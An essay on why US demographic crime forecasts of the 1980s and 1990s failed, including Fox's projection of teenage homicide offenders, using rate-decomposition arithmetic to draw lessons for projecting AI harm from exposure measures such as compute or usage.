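# What failed demographic crime forecasts teach about extrapolating AI risk trends

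## How a forecast from population figures works

Demographic crime forecasting predicts a country's future crime from the age make-up of its population. Young people commit a large share of crime, so knowing how many young people there will be seems to help predict how much crime there will be. American criminologists used this method from the 1970s to the 1990s, and *The Indeterminacy of Forecasts of Crime Rates and Juvenile Offenses* (Land and McCall, 2001) describes two times it failed. Forecasters expected crime to fall in the 1980s, as the small generation born after the baby boom reached its late teens, but violent crime rose from 1985 to 1993. In the mid-1990s, several criminologists expected a surge because the number of teenagers was about to grow. Instead, offence rates among juveniles and young adults fell so fast that by 1998 some were at levels last seen in the early 1970s.

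Some projections of harm from artificial intelligence work the same way. Each is based on one measurable quantity, such as the computing used to train a model or the number of people using one, and expected harm rises or falls with it. The crime forecasts may be a warning about these projections, but that argument still has to be tested. The forecasts were too low once and too high once, so they give no reason to assume that AI harm will be larger or smaller than projected.

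### Counting offenders before they offend

Most studies of criminal careers find that participation in crime peaks at around ages 15 to 19 and declines in the early twenties, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Criminal Career Patterns* (2014). Arrests at the time of the forecasts followed a similar age pattern. Marvell and Moody report in *Age Structure and Crime Rates* that people aged 15 to 24 made up 46% of those arrested in 1988 for index crimes, the FBI's list of serious violent and property offences. For property crime, arrest rates at the peak ages were typically more than ten times those of middle-aged adults.

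Population figures appeal to forecasters because the teenagers of the near future have already been born. Americans aged 15 to 24 in 1990 were born roughly between 1965 and 1975, so anyone making a forecast in 1980 could look up how many of them there were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Population Projections* page describes the standard technique. Statisticians take each birth cohort (everyone born in a given year) and move it forward a year at a time, using expected survival rates and net migration. Deaths and migration don't change the size of a teenage cohort very much. Births are harder to predict. Land and McCall point out that demographers failed to anticipate the baby boom, and then how far fertility would drop after it. So a forecast of the number of 15-year-olds is reliable for about fifteen years and much less reliable beyond that.

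The age pattern of crime is less reliable than the population count. In 1983 the criminologists Hirschi and Gottfredson argued that the relationship between age and crime is largely invariant. Marvell and Moody thought this claim overstated, and later data support them. The arrest rate for American men once peaked around age 18, but by 2019 it peaked at 27, according to *The End of the Age-Crime Curve?* *The age–crime curve is dead, long live the age–crime curve!* (2025) reports that the peak age of arrest had reached 32 by 2024, although it stayed near its historical norm for murder and robbery. South Korea never fitted the pattern well. Adolescents there account for a very small proportion of arrests for anything except ordinary theft, according to *Examining the stability and change in age-crime relation in South Korea, 1980–2019*.

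In both American papers, offending within a group of people born in the same years still drops off after the teens for most offences. But recent generations seem to offend less overall, at least for burglary and theft, so older and more crime-prone generations make up a larger share of arrests. Demographers call a difference that stays with people born in the same years a cohort effect. A single year's arrest table mixes cohort effects with the effects of ageing, so a forecaster who attributes the whole pattern to ageing will go wrong when a generation with different offending rates reaches the same ages.

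### The arithmetic

Call the quantity of whatever can produce the harm the exposure, $N$, and the harm per unit of exposure the harm rate, $r$. In crime forecasting the exposure is the number of people in an age group. The harm rate is the number of offences (or offenders) per 100,000 of them, which criminologists call an age-specific rate. Total harm $H$ is the sum over all groups $g$:

$$H = \sum_g N_g\, r_g$$

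With head counts for $N$, this gives a number of offences. With shares of the population, it gives the overall crime rate.

In an invented country, young people are 10% of the population and commit 50 offences per 100,000, while everyone else commits 5. The overall rate is 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 5, or 9.5 per 100,000. The young share then grows to 12% in two scenarios, one with the youth rate unchanged and one with it cut in half.

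| | Young share | Youth rate | Rate for everyone else | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50 | 5 | 9.5 |
| More young people | 12% | 50 | 5 | 10.4 |
| More young people, at half the rate | 12% | 25 | 5 | 7.4 |

10.4 is a constant-rate projection. The forecaster lets exposure change but holds every harm rate at its value in the base year, the last year with observed figures. If the true outcome is 7.4, the forecaster predicted the number of young people exactly but got the direction of crime wrong.

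A 15% fall in the youth rate, from 50 to 42.5, is enough to return the overall rate to 9.5 and cancel the demographic increase. Real youth rates change by much more than that. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Who Gets Arrested in America* (2025) puts the juvenile arrest rate for violent crime at 976 per 100,000 in 1994 and 242 in 2024.

Once the later figures are in, an analyst can divide the change into two parts. For a single group,

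$$\Delta H = \bar r\,\Delta N + \bar N\,\Delta r$$

where $\Delta$ means the later value minus the earlier one and a bar means the average of the two. The term $\bar r\,\Delta N$ is the composition effect, the part of the change that comes from the size or mix of the exposed groups. The term $\bar N\,\Delta r$ is the rate effect, the part that comes from the harm rate. Multiplying out the right-hand side leaves $N_2 r_2 - N_1 r_1$, so the split is exact. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the method in 1955, and Riffe, Tursun-zade and Trias Llimós (2024), in *Arriaga meets Kitagawa*, set out the version for several groups.

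In the invented country, the overall rate fell from 9.5 to 7.4, a change of −2.1. The young share rose by 0.02 at an average rate of 37.5, and everyone else's share fell by 0.02 at a rate of 5, which makes a composition effect of +0.65. The rate effect is the average young share, 0.11, times the change in the young rate, −25, or −2.75. The two effects add up to −2.1. The composition effect is smaller than the 0.9 rise in the table because the formula gives the extra young people the average of the old and new rates. Riffe and colleagues warn that only the summed composition effect is meaningful, since the young gained two percentage points of the population because everyone else lost two, and the effects of those changes can't be separated.

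Researchers did this kind of accounting for the crime wave of the 1960s, when the baby boomers were coming of age. Demography clearly contributed to the rise, but researchers disagreed about how much. Land and McCall report that Sagi and Wellford, writing for a presidential commission, attributed 24% of the increase in index offences between 1958 and 1964 to growth in the young age groups. Other estimates for the decade, collected by Marvell and Moody, range from 12% to as much as 80%.

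Even if age strongly predicts who offends, it does not follow that changes in age structure drive changes in crime. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives a similar example for poverty: race may well predict whether a person is poor, while a change in the racial mix between two years explains little of the change in the poverty rate, perhaps because the mix barely changed. Likewise, a twentyfold difference in offending rates between teenagers and pensioners contributes nothing to the trend in crime if their shares of the population stay the same.

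A constant-rate projection sets $\Delta r$ to zero, leaving only the composition effect. Land and McCall think this can work tolerably well when age-specific rates are stable, as they were for a while in the 1970s. The forecaster then mainly has to trace the Census Bureau's age figures forward. The error can be large when the rates change direction, and the population figures contain no sign that this is about to happen.

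### Projection and forecast

A projection is what follows if certain assumptions hold, whereas a forecast is what somebody expects to happen. A projection can be wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong. For example, the projection "If youth rates stay at 50, the overall rate will be 10.4" is still true if the overall rate turns out to be 7.4 because youth rates didn't stay at 50.

According to Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, demographers didn't distinguish projections from forecasts until the mid-1940s, when an unexpected rise in the birth rate showed that the official population figures were badly wrong. Demand for numbers about the future was strong, so agencies had to keep publishing them, and calling them projections protected the agencies from blame. Users still read them as forecasts, reasoning that a census office was unlikely to choose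 assumptions it thought unreasonable.

Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, side with the users. They argue that a demographer could compute any number of projections but publishes only a few, most likely chosen because they seem the most probable. They therefore consider the distinction false whenever the author intends to predict, even implicitly. That seems right as a rule for judging published work, but it would be unfair to hold authors to an outcome they explicitly made conditional on an assumption. It is fairer to ask whether they had grounds for the assumption and told readers how much the result depended on it.

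### Which crime?

A change in a crime rate may come from errors in the data rather than from a composition effect or a rate effect. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, put this simpler explanation ahead of both. American crime data come from police records, arrest counts and a survey of victims, which often disagree.

Police forces have sent the FBI their records of reported crime since 1930, but most crimes are never reported. Since 1973, the government has also run a survey that asks people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. It now interviews about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. According to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025), 57% of aggravated assaults and 41% of simple assaults were reported to the police in 2023. The survey doesn't cover homicide,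 crimes against businesses, children under 12, or people who are homeless or in institutions.

Survey and police figures for violent crime differ a lot. For 2024, *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) reports a survey rate of 8.9 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older, excluding simple assault, and a police-recorded rate of 3.7 violent crimes per 1,000 residents. The two series show much the same trend over decades, but they can move in opposite directions over a year or two. Between 2021 and 2022, violent crime fell 2% in the FBI's figures and rose 75% in the survey, partly because the survey assigns incidents to the year of the interview.

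Lauritsen and Lopez cite an analysis that attributed part of the rise in recorded violence between 1973 and 1992 to better recording by police. Marvell and Moody found that victimizations in the survey generally declined from the mid-1970s, along with the young share of the population, and turned upward only in 1987 and 1988. Someone who trusted the survey would have thought the prediction of falling crime was doing reasonably well until then.

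Arrest counts are the weakest of the three measures of how much crime there is, but forecasters took their age-specific rates from them because a burglary report seldom includes the burglar's age. WYDaily (2026) reports that in 2025 police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and only 17.4% of reported property crimes, either by arrest or by what the FBI calls exceptional means. The offenders police catch may differ in age from the rest. Older offenders may be better at getting away, which would make offenders as a group look younger than they are, while officers may let children off with a warning, which would have the opposite effect. Marvell and Moody cite a 1972 survey in three states that asked people whether they would steal something worth about $50 if they badly wanted or needed it. Among those aged 15 to 24, 21% said yes, compared with 14% of those aged 25 to 44, yet the younger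 group's larceny arrest rate was about four times the older group's. People may not act as they say they would, so this doesn't settle much, but it leaves open how much of the age curve reflects offenders' behaviour and how much reflects police behaviour.

### The same quantities in AI

A projection of AI harm also needs an exposure and a harm rate. The exposure could be training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It could also be the number of models above some size, or use, meaning how many people or organisations have taken up a technology and how much they do with it. An adoption curve shows use over time. The harm rate is then the harm per model, or per million uses. If uses of a system double, total frauds double if the number of frauds per million uses stays the same, but don't change if that number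 halves.

The formula fits users and uses most easily, because a use can cause harm, just as a teenager can commit a crime. It fits compute awkwardly because an arithmetic operation harms nobody. Anyone projecting danger from compute has to estimate from the number of operations what a model can do, and then what people (or the model) will do with that ability. The harm rate has to account for both steps.

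Crime forecasters had an easier problem than AI forecasters because they nearly knew half of the formula in advance. A criminologist in 1980 could count the children who would be teenagers in 1990. AI forecasters have no equivalent of a birth register. The number of AI models and users ten years from now depends on investment, prices and laws that nobody has settled yet, so an AI projection can be wrong about exposure as well as the harm rate.

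## The forecasts of falling crime in the 1980s

Criminologists came to trust age structure as a guide to crime because it had helped to explain the crime wave of the 1960s. Sagi and Wellford estimated that changes in age structure alone accounted for 24% of the rise in crime between 1958 and 1964. Land and McCall report that the share was 46% when Sagi and Wellford also allowed for changes in race and place of residence. Sagi and Wellford made no forecast, but they noted that population estimates made it possible to project crime one or two decades ahead.

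Even the 46% estimate leaves more than half of the rise to other causes. Wellford later extended the analysis to 1969 and found that violent crime per head had risen 165%, and would still have risen 148% if the age structure had stayed fixed. For property crime, the figures were 117% and 92%. He also found that, with one exception, each birth cohort of the baby boom had higher crime rates than the one before. A forecaster who assumed at the start of the 1960s that age-specific rates would stay constant would therefore have missed most of the increase in crime.

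Rates were steadier in the 1970s. Blumstein (1995), in *Youth Violence, Guns, and the Illicit-Drug Industry*, found that murder arrest rates at ages 18 to 24 were virtually the same from 1970 to 1985. That may be a little strong, since he plotted those years only at five-year intervals. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Homicide trends in the U.S.*, which counts offenders rather than arrests, gives that age group a rate of 22.8 per 100,000 in 1976, 30.0 in 1980 and 22.2 in 1984. Still, the rate had no lasting upward trend, and the largest generation in American history was about to leave its most crime-prone years.

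### Three forecasts

James Alan Fox's *Forecasting Crime Data* (1978) contained the first published forecasts of American crime rates from a regression model. Fox fitted linked equations to national data for 1950 to 1974 on crime rates, the share of crimes police cleared, the size of police forces and police spending, along with the population's age, race and economic circumstances. He expected violent crime to fall in the 1980s and rise again in the 1990s.

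Despite all those variables, the forecast depended mainly on the Census Bureau's projections of population by age and race. This is hard to avoid, because forecasting with an equation requires future values for every variable in it. In the mid-1970s, nobody knew what police budgets would be in 1990, but the future 20-year-olds were already in school.

Lawrence Cohen and Kenneth Land (1987) studied homicide and vehicle theft from 1946 to 1984. (Land later reviewed these forecasts with McCall.) They regressed the homicide rate on the share of the population aged 15 to 29, and the vehicle theft rate on the share aged 15 to 24, the peak ages for each offence. They controlled for unemployment, imprisonment and opportunities for crime.

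Cohen and Land mainly asked whether crime would fall as much when the baby boomers aged as it had risen when they were young. Greenberg, another criminologist, had argued that it might not, because a crime-prone generation might keep offending at high rates throughout life. To test this, Cohen and Land added a term that let the link between the young share and crime change after 1965. The term wasn't statistically significant, so they concluded that the relationship was symmetric. They cautiously forecast that both crimes would generally decline into the mid-1990s and then increase. Their test used data up to 1984, so it could only rule out a change in the relationship before then.

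The third and simplest forecast came from Steffensmeier and Harer (1987). In *Is the crime rate really falling?*, they found that population ageing explained about 40% of the drop in the overall index rate between 1980 and 1984. They then projected crime to 2000 by applying constant crime rates to the Census Bureau's age figures. The group aged 15 to 24, at high risk of committing property crime, would shrink sharply into the early 1990s. The group aged 15 to 35, at high risk of violent crime, would shrink steadily until after 2000. On these assumptions, violent crime would fall about 13% between 1980 and 2000 and property crime about 20%, with property crime levelling off in the mid-1990s and then rising slightly.

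If ageing explained 40% of the drop, other factors explained the remaining 60%, probably including changes in the age-specific rates that the projection held fixed. The two 1987 studies also differed on which crimes age affected. Cohen and Land attributed about 58% of the year-to-year change in homicide to age structure, and 26% of the change in vehicle theft. Steffensmeier and Harer attributed none of the early-1980s decline in homicide to age, but about two-thirds of the decline in vehicle theft. The studies covered different periods, and Cohen and Land argued that their measure also captured the number of potential young victims. But two methods that produce such different results for the past don't give much independent support to each other's forecasts, even when both predict a fall.

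In fairness to the forecasters, Marvell and Moody note that they warned that other forces might outweigh demography.

### Down for five years, then up

Crime did fall at first. The rates below, per 100,000 people, are FBI figures from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Crimes and Crime Rates by Type of Offense* (2003).

| | 1980 | 1984 | 1991 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 596.6 | 539.2 | 758.2 | 506.5 |
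| Property crime | 5,353.3 | 4,492.1 | 5,140.2 | 3,618.3 |
| Murder | 10.2 | 7.9 | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| Vehicle theft | 502.2 | 437.7 | 659.0 | 412.2 |

Between 1980 and 1984 violent crime fell 10% and property crime 16%. Over the next seven years violent crime rose 41% and property crime 14%. Steffensmeier and Harer's projection implied that property crime would fall roughly 9% between 1984 and 1990, but it rose 13%. Meanwhile the share of the population aged 15 to 24 was shrinking faster and faster. In *Trends in Juvenile Violence*, Fox (1996) called the downturn his model had predicted "short-lived" and wrote that by 1986 the trend had "most unexpectedly" turned.

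The demographic part of the forecasts came true. Steffensmeier and Harer (1991) returned to the question in *Did Crime Rise or Fall During the Reagan Presidency?*, using data up to 1988. The FBI's index rate had fallen 4% since 1980, but after adjusting for age they found a 7% rise. In the national victim survey the rate had fallen 17%, or 7% after the adjustment. In both sources, then, the ageing of the population lowered the crime rate by about a tenth. The rate effect was upward in the police figures but downward in the survey. Homicide is a better test because police learn of most killings, so the count doesn't depend on survey responses.

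### Teenage homicide from 1984 to 1994

According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1,359 people aged 14 to 17 committed homicide in 1984, a rate of 9.2 per 100,000. In 1994 the number was 4,384 and the rate 31.2. Dividing each number by its rate gives the population of that age, which fell from about 14.8 million to 14.1 million. With population in units of 100,000, the split between the two effects is:

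$$\bar r\,\Delta N = 20.2 \times (140.51 - 147.72) \approx -146$$

$$\bar N\,\Delta r = 144.1 \times (31.2 - 9.2) \approx +3{,}170$$

The fall in the number of teenagers reduced the number of offenders by about 146, while the rise in their harm rate increased it by about 3,170. A forecaster in 1984 who knew exactly how many teenagers there would be in 1994, but held their harm rate constant, would have predicted about 1,290 offenders, and the actual number was 3.4 times that.

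The conclusion is much the same if the comparison starts in 1980 instead of 1984. Starting in 1984 could favor the conclusion, because the teenage rate that year was the lowest since the series began in 1976. From 1980, when the rate was 13.0, the composition effect is about −440 and the rate effect about +2,740. How unsolved killings are treated matters more for the level of the rate. Fox counted only known offenders and got rates of 7.0 in 1985 and 19.1 in 1994, while the Bureau's later table has 10.5 and 31.2. The rate roughly tripled in both series.

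The same calculation for the other age groups, rounded to the nearest ten, gives this:

| Age | Offenders, 1984 | Offenders, 1994 | Composition effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 1,359 | 4,384 | −150 | +3,170 |
| 18–24 | 6,459 | 10,525 | −1,040 | +5,100 |
| 25–34 | 6,927 | 6,295 | +200 | −830 |
| 35–49 | 3,808 | 3,868 | +1,200 | −1,140 |
| 50 and over | 1,711 | 1,208 | +140 | −640 |

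Murder rates rose among people under 25 and fell among everyone older. A projection from 1984 that held each age group's rate constant would therefore have been far too low for the young and too high for the rest. These errors partly cancel in a projection of the national murder rate, which rose much less than the teenage rate partly because the rate among older people fell.

### Crack and handguns

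The best-known explanation of the rise is Blumstein's. Crack cocaine reached the largest cities, such as New York and Los Angeles, in about 1985. It was cheap enough for poor customers to buy one dose at a time, so the number of sales rose and dealers needed more sellers. They recruited juveniles, who would work for less than adults, faced lighter punishment and took more risks. Many of the recruits were young black men in poor city neighbourhoods who saw few other ways to make a living.

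These sellers carried drugs and cash and couldn't call the police if somebody robbed them, so they armed themselves. Other teenagers at their schools and on their streets then got guns too, for protection or status, and as more teenagers carried guns, others had a stronger reason to do the same. Fights that would once have caused minor injuries ended in shootings.

Blumstein supports this with three things that more than doubled between 1985 and 1992, each alongside something similar that didn't grow:

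- Homicide rates at ages 18 and under more than doubled, while rates at 24 and over didn't grow.
- Juvenile homicides with guns more than doubled, while those without guns stayed flat.
- Drug arrest rates more than doubled for non-white juveniles but didn't rise for white ones.

A general decline in morals or family life is a poor explanation for these comparisons, since such a decline should have increased stabbings as well as shootings. Blumstein also points out that poverty and single parenthood had been changing gradually for years, which doesn't fit a sudden break in the mid-1980s.

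The spread of guns beyond the drug trade is harder to establish. White juveniles seem to have had little part in selling crack, yet their homicide arrest rate rose about 80%, compared with about 120% for non-white juveniles. Blumstein (1996), in *Youth Violence, Guns, and Illicit Drug Markets*, notes that the rise among white juveniles began in 1988, three years after the rise among non-white juveniles, which is what one would expect if guns were spreading outwards. Drug arrests also fell somewhat after 1989 without a matching fall in murder arrests, perhaps because the guns were still around. These patterns fit his account, though arrest figures also reflect where police choose to look. He called the account a hypothesis and proposed checking whether homicide rose in each city soon after crack arrived there.

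A rival account, described in The Trace (2018), attributes the murders mainly to the supply of guns. Two professors, Williams and Bartley, doubt that crack drove the murder rate. No government count of private gun ownership exists, so they used gun suicides to estimate it. When gun homicides among young black men fell, suicides in that group fell too, which the professors take as evidence that fewer of them had guns. They also argue that if crack had caused the killings, its decline should have come before the decline in homicide. The two accounts largely overlap, because both concern killings with guns, but they differ over why so many teenagers had them.

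Blumstein estimated how many murders people aged 15 to 22 would have committed from 1986 to 1992 if their murder rates had stayed at their 1970 to 1985 averages. They actually committed 18,600 more, which was about 12% of all murders in those years. This excess is roughly the rate effect for that age group, relative to a forecast that assumed constant rates.

It was unclear at the time whether these teenagers would stay unusually violent into their thirties, which would have been a cohort effect. *Demography is Not Destiny*, a draft book chapter from 2026, cites later research in which their arrest rates for violence came to resemble those of other generations as they aged. Researchers therefore tend to attribute the surge to a period effect, a change in the conditions of the time. The label is slightly awkward because such a change normally affects people of every age, and rates among older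 adults were falling.

Crime had already risen in 1985 and 1986 by the time Cohen and Land published, and one of the three explanations they offered was a short-term "drugs/crime bubble" that their models couldn't capture. Land and McCall later called this "somewhat prophetic". It was a good guess, but Cohen and Land didn't estimate the bubble's size or duration, and a forecaster could explain away almost any miss as a bubble. Violent crime didn't start falling until after 1991.

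Land and McCall also identify an error that forecasters could have avoided without foreseeing crack. These forecasts assumed that the relatively low age-specific rates of the mid-1980s would last. Land and McCall call this continuity bias, the tendency of a forecast to carry forward the level or trend of the years just before its base year. Age-specific rates had already changed substantially in the 1960s.

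### The level in 2000

By 2000, crime was well below its 1980 level, as a reader of the 1987 forecasts might have expected. Steffensmeier and Harer forecast a 13% fall in violent crime, which would have brought the FBI's rate down to 519 per 100,000 in 2000. The actual rate was 506.5. Their forecast for property crime was less accurate, as it fell 32% rather than the 20% they predicted.

The close match for violent crime may be a coincidence that depends on whether robbery is included. The FBI counts robbery as a violent crime, but Steffensmeier and Harer discuss it separately from "person crimes". If their projection left robbery out, it should be compared with the combined rate of murder, rape and aggravated assault, which rose 5%, from 345.5 to 361.5, instead of falling 13% as they predicted.

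Suppose that robbery was included and the match is real. A straight line between the forecasters' starting and finishing points passes through about 554 in 1991, when the actual rate was 758. Steffensmeier and Harer (1999), in *Making sense of recent U.S. crime trends, 1980 to 1996/1998*, found that police-recorded crime, adjusted for age, rose in the 1980s but was back at about its 1980 level by the later 1990s. The assumption of constant rates was badly wrong for years and then became roughly right again, and the method predicted neither change. The forecasters deserve credit for the direction and rough size of the composition effect, but not for the final level. The final level also would not have helped anyone deciding how many prison places or police officers to pay for in 1991. Rosenfeld observes in *Crime Dynamics* (2024) that criminal justice planning rarely extends more than a few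 years ahead.

*Demography is Not Destiny* judges Cohen and Land less harshly, calling their prediction of falling crime into the 1990s and early 2000s "largely vindicated" despite the missed reversal. That seems too generous. Cohen and Land expected homicide and vehicle theft to decline into the mid-1990s and then increase. Both instead rose from 1984 to 1991 and fell in the late 1990s. Between 1995 and 2000, murder fell from 8.2 to 5.5 per 100,000, and vehicle theft from 560.3 to 412.2.

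Fox had expected violent crime to fall between 1980 and 1990 and rise between 1990 and 2000. Instead, it rose 22% in the first decade and fell 31% in the second. When he published his next major forecast, in 1996, he had seen the rise but only the beginning of the fall.

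## The forecast of 5,000 teenage killers a year

In August 1995 Fox briefed Janet Reno, the US Attorney General, on youth violence, and he published the briefing as a report in March 1996. He now thought it misleading to track a single violent crime rate for the whole country, because murder rates were falling among adults and rising among the young. So this time he made a forecast only for people aged 14 to 17.

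### The lower line

Fox began with the Supplementary Homicide Reports, in which police forces give the FBI details of each killing, including the offender's age, sex and race if known. Some forces send nothing, so he weighted the records upwards, by 8.75% on average, to match the FBI's national count of homicides. He then divided the number of offenders by the Census Bureau's population estimates to get a rate for each year from 1976 to 1994.

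For ages 14 to 17 the rate went from 7.0 per 100,000 in 1985 to 19.1 in 1994, a rise of 172%. The percentage depends a good deal on the starting year: it is 125% from 1980 and 208% from 1984. Most of the rise also came early. The rate more than doubled between 1985 and 1990, then grew by 18% over the next four years. (Fox's summary gives 22% for those four years, and an 18% fall among adults over 25. His own table has the two figures the other way round.)

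These rates leave out killers whom the police couldn't describe. For the forecast, Fox estimated how many of them were teenagers, based on what the police knew about the victim and the incident. Adding them brought the 1994 total to nearly 4,000 teenage offenders.

Fox then made a constant-rate projection, holding the offending rate for each combination of age, race and sex at its current value. The number of 14- to 17-year-olds would grow 20% by 2005, and the number of black teenagers 26%. Growth of 20% on a base of 4,000 gives only 4,800, while Fox's figure was "almost 5,000". The changing racial mix probably accounts for the difference, because black teenagers made up 61% of the known offenders in this age group between 1988 and 1994. Weighting each group's growth by its share of offenders raises the total by about 23%, to 4,900.

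Fox measured the expected 20% growth in the teenage population from a low point. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' later table implies that there were 16.7 million people aged 14 to 17 in 1976 and 14.1 million in 1994, so the growth would do little more than restore the 1976 number. In 1976, that many teenagers had included about 1,900 homicide offenders. The difference between 1,900 and almost 5,000 came from the rate of offending. Fox had evidence for this, since he pointed out that the recent surge had happened while the teenage population was shrinking.

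### The upper line

Fox's graph has a second line, based on the assumption that the rate keeps climbing as it did from 1985 to 1994. Later authors read its 2005 endpoint differently. Land and McCall put it at nearly 9,000 offenders in one passage and about 8,500 in another. The legal scholar Franklin Zimring, in his chapter of *Choosing the Future for American Juvenile Justice* (Zimring and Tanenhaus, 2014), puts it at 8,000.

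A straight line would give the higher readings. The rate for known offenders rose 12.1 points in nine years. Eleven more years at that pace would take it to 33.9, or 1.77 times its 1994 level, and 1.77 times 4,900 is about 8,700. If Fox had instead continued the average percentage growth, he would have reached more than 16,000. He could therefore have drawn a more alarming line than his upper one from the same data.

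Neither line on Fox's graph shows the rate falling. The lower line, which Fox labelled "low", keeps the rate near its record, and the other has it repeatedly setting new records. The 1994 rate was the second highest in the 19-year series, 0.2 below the 1993 rate. Zimring notes that even the "low" line leads to the highest number of teenage killers ever recorded.

Zimring also complains that Fox had no explanation for the rise and so no basis for projecting it. That is a little unfair, because Fox mentions drugs, guns, a more casual attitude to violence, cuts in programmes for young people, and the 57% of children who lacked a parent at home full time. But Fox's calculation includes none of these, and poor supervision can't easily explain why only gun killings increased.

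### The 1997 update

Fox's data stopped in 1994, and the teenage rate was already dropping when his report came out. For 1996, two years after the base year, Land and McCall compare the lower line's value of about 4,000 offenders with an actual number of about 3,000.

In 1997 the Bureau of Justice Statistics published Fox's update, with data through 1996. Its offending rates are higher than those in the first report because they all include the estimated share of unidentified killers. The teenage rate was 30.2 in 1993, 29.3 in 1994, 23.6 in 1995 and 19.8 in 1996. Fox welcomed the fall but thought it "premature" to say the problem had disappeared, because the rate was still twice as high as in 1985.

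The new forecast had one line instead of two. Fox applied the average rate for 1994 to 1996 to the projected population and found that the number of teenage killers "could once again surpass 4,000". Averaging over several years is sensible when rates fluctuate, but here it raised the forecast, because the average, 24.2, was over a fifth higher than the 1996 rate. Using the 1996 rate alone would have given roughly 3,300.

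Fox wrote that even if rates continued to "decline somewhat", population growth could still increase the number of killings by teenagers. Between 1996 and 2005 the age group grew by about 16%, so killings would have increased only if the rate had fallen by less than about 14%, but it fell by 56%.

### What happened by 2005

The Bureau later estimated that 1,612 people aged 14 to 17 committed homicide in 2005. Fox's lower projection was about three times that number, his upper projection at least five times, and his 1997 forecast about two and a half times.

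Zimring reports a larger error for the lower line, five to one, because he compares almost 5,000 with the 1,073 arrests in that age group in 2005. But Fox was forecasting all offenders, including those the police never identified, whom arrests leave out. Arrests were 67% of the estimated 1,612 offenders in 2005, about the share one would expect. In 1994, the rate for known offenders was 65% of the rate Fox later published with unidentified killers included. Three to one is therefore the fairer ratio, although it relies on an estimate. Fox's method assumes that unsolved killings resemble solved ones with similar victims in the same place and year. If police find teenage killers more easily than older ones, perhaps because teenagers often act in groups, the estimates for teenagers are too high.

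Group offending also means that 5,000 teenage killers would have caused fewer than 5,000 deaths. Zimring found that homicides by people under 18 in the late 2000s led to about two arrests per victim, compared with almost exactly one for offenders aged 25 and over.

The Bureau's table also allows the same split as for the previous decade. Its rates and offender numbers imply that the population aged 14 to 17 grew from 14.05 million in 1994 to 17.33 million in 2005, while the rate fell from 31.2 to 9.3. With population again in units of 100,000:

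$$\bar r\,\Delta N = 20.25 \times (173.33 - 140.51) \approx +660$$

$$\bar N\,\Delta r = 156.9 \times (9.3 - 31.2) \approx -3{,}440$$

The number of offenders fell by 2,772, even though growth in the number of teenagers added about 660. Fox forecast that the teenage population would grow 20%, and it grew 23%. This nearly correct forecast was almost no help in predicting the number of offenders, because population growth had only a small effect on that number. A 19% fall in the offending rate was enough to cancel eleven years of population growth, and the rate fell 20% between 1994 and 1995 alone.

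Fox also expected the violent teenagers of the mid-1990s to become "more violent young adults". People who were 14 to 17 in 1994 were 18 to 21 in 1998. By then the homicide rate for ages 18 to 24 had fallen from 40.8 to 31.8, and in 2004 it was 25.2.

### Continuity bias and the base year

Fox's two lines show the two forms of continuity bias. The lower line carries forward the level of the last observed year, and the upper line extends the trend of the years before it. Land and McCall find the same bias in demographers' forecasts from the early 1970s, which tended to assume that death rates among adults and the elderly, stable for about a decade, would stay stable indefinitely.

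The latest year is usually the obvious starting point for a projection. The table below shows how much the forecast depended on that choice. Each row gives the projected number of offenders aged 14 to 17 in 2005, holding a different year's rate constant. Every row uses the 2005 population implied by the Bureau's figures, so all the error comes from the rate.

| Base year | Rate held constant | Projected offenders, 2005 | Ratio to actual (1,612) |
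|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 9.2 | 1,590 | 1.0 |
| 1990 | 25.7 | 4,450 | 2.8 |
| 1994 | 31.2 | 5,410 | 3.4 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 3,640 | 2.3 |
| 2000 | 9.5 | 1,650 | 1.0 |
| Average, 1980–94 | 18.1 | 3,140 | 1.9 |

The projection from 1994 is higher than Fox's own because the Bureau later raised its estimate of that year's offenders to 4,384. The projection from 1984 is almost exactly right, but only by luck, because the rate more than tripled and then fell back to where it had been. The projection from 2000 is right because the rate stayed between 8.8 and 9.5 for the next five years.

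The timing of the request probably added to the error. An Attorney General is more likely to ask for a briefing on youth violence after ten years of rising murder rates than after ten quiet ones. If governments tend to commission forecasts when things look bad, the base years will tend to be bad years, and even a forecaster who isn't alarmist will often overestimate.

To show how arbitrary the choice is, Zimring repeats Fox's exercise with 2005 as the base year. One projection holds the new low rate constant and the other continues the recent fall, so neither shows juvenile homicide rates rising. That confidence rests only on the recent fall, not on anything about teenagers or their circumstances.

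Zimring proposes treating a return to historically normal rates as a serious possibility. He suggests that Fox could have used the average from 1980 to 1994 as his middle estimate. As the table shows, that estimate would have been much more accurate, but still almost twice the actual number.

Rates don't always return to normal, though. The homicide rate for ages 35 to 49 fell from 12.8 in 1980 to 6.8 in 1994, and by 2005 it was lower still, at 5.1. Expecting a return to normal also doesn't help much with timing. The teenage rate was already at a record in 1990, and it rose for three more years. Zimring's weaker claim, that a projection without a line showing a return to normal is presumptively deficient, seems right. Fox could have drawn a fall as a third line without predicting it. Land and McCall later included a fall in their projection range, though by then they could see the rate falling.

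### A condition or a prediction?

Fox calls the forecast "erroneous" in the abstract of *Crime forecasting and the disappearing juvenile crime wave* (2024), but he has declined to apologise for any lasting effect it had on how courts punish young offenders. "One of the things about forecasts is that they're sometimes wrong," he told The Marshall Project in *Superpredator* (2020). The title is another academic's word for a supposed new breed of remorseless teenage criminal, and Fox says he never used it. He defends himself most fully in Retro Report's *Combating the myth of the superpredator*, where he agrees that he sounded an alarm, in strong language, about what might happen "if we didn't react quickly".

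On this account, Fox was describing what would happen under certain conditions. Land and McCall similarly suggest that he may have meant to show what a recent trend implied.

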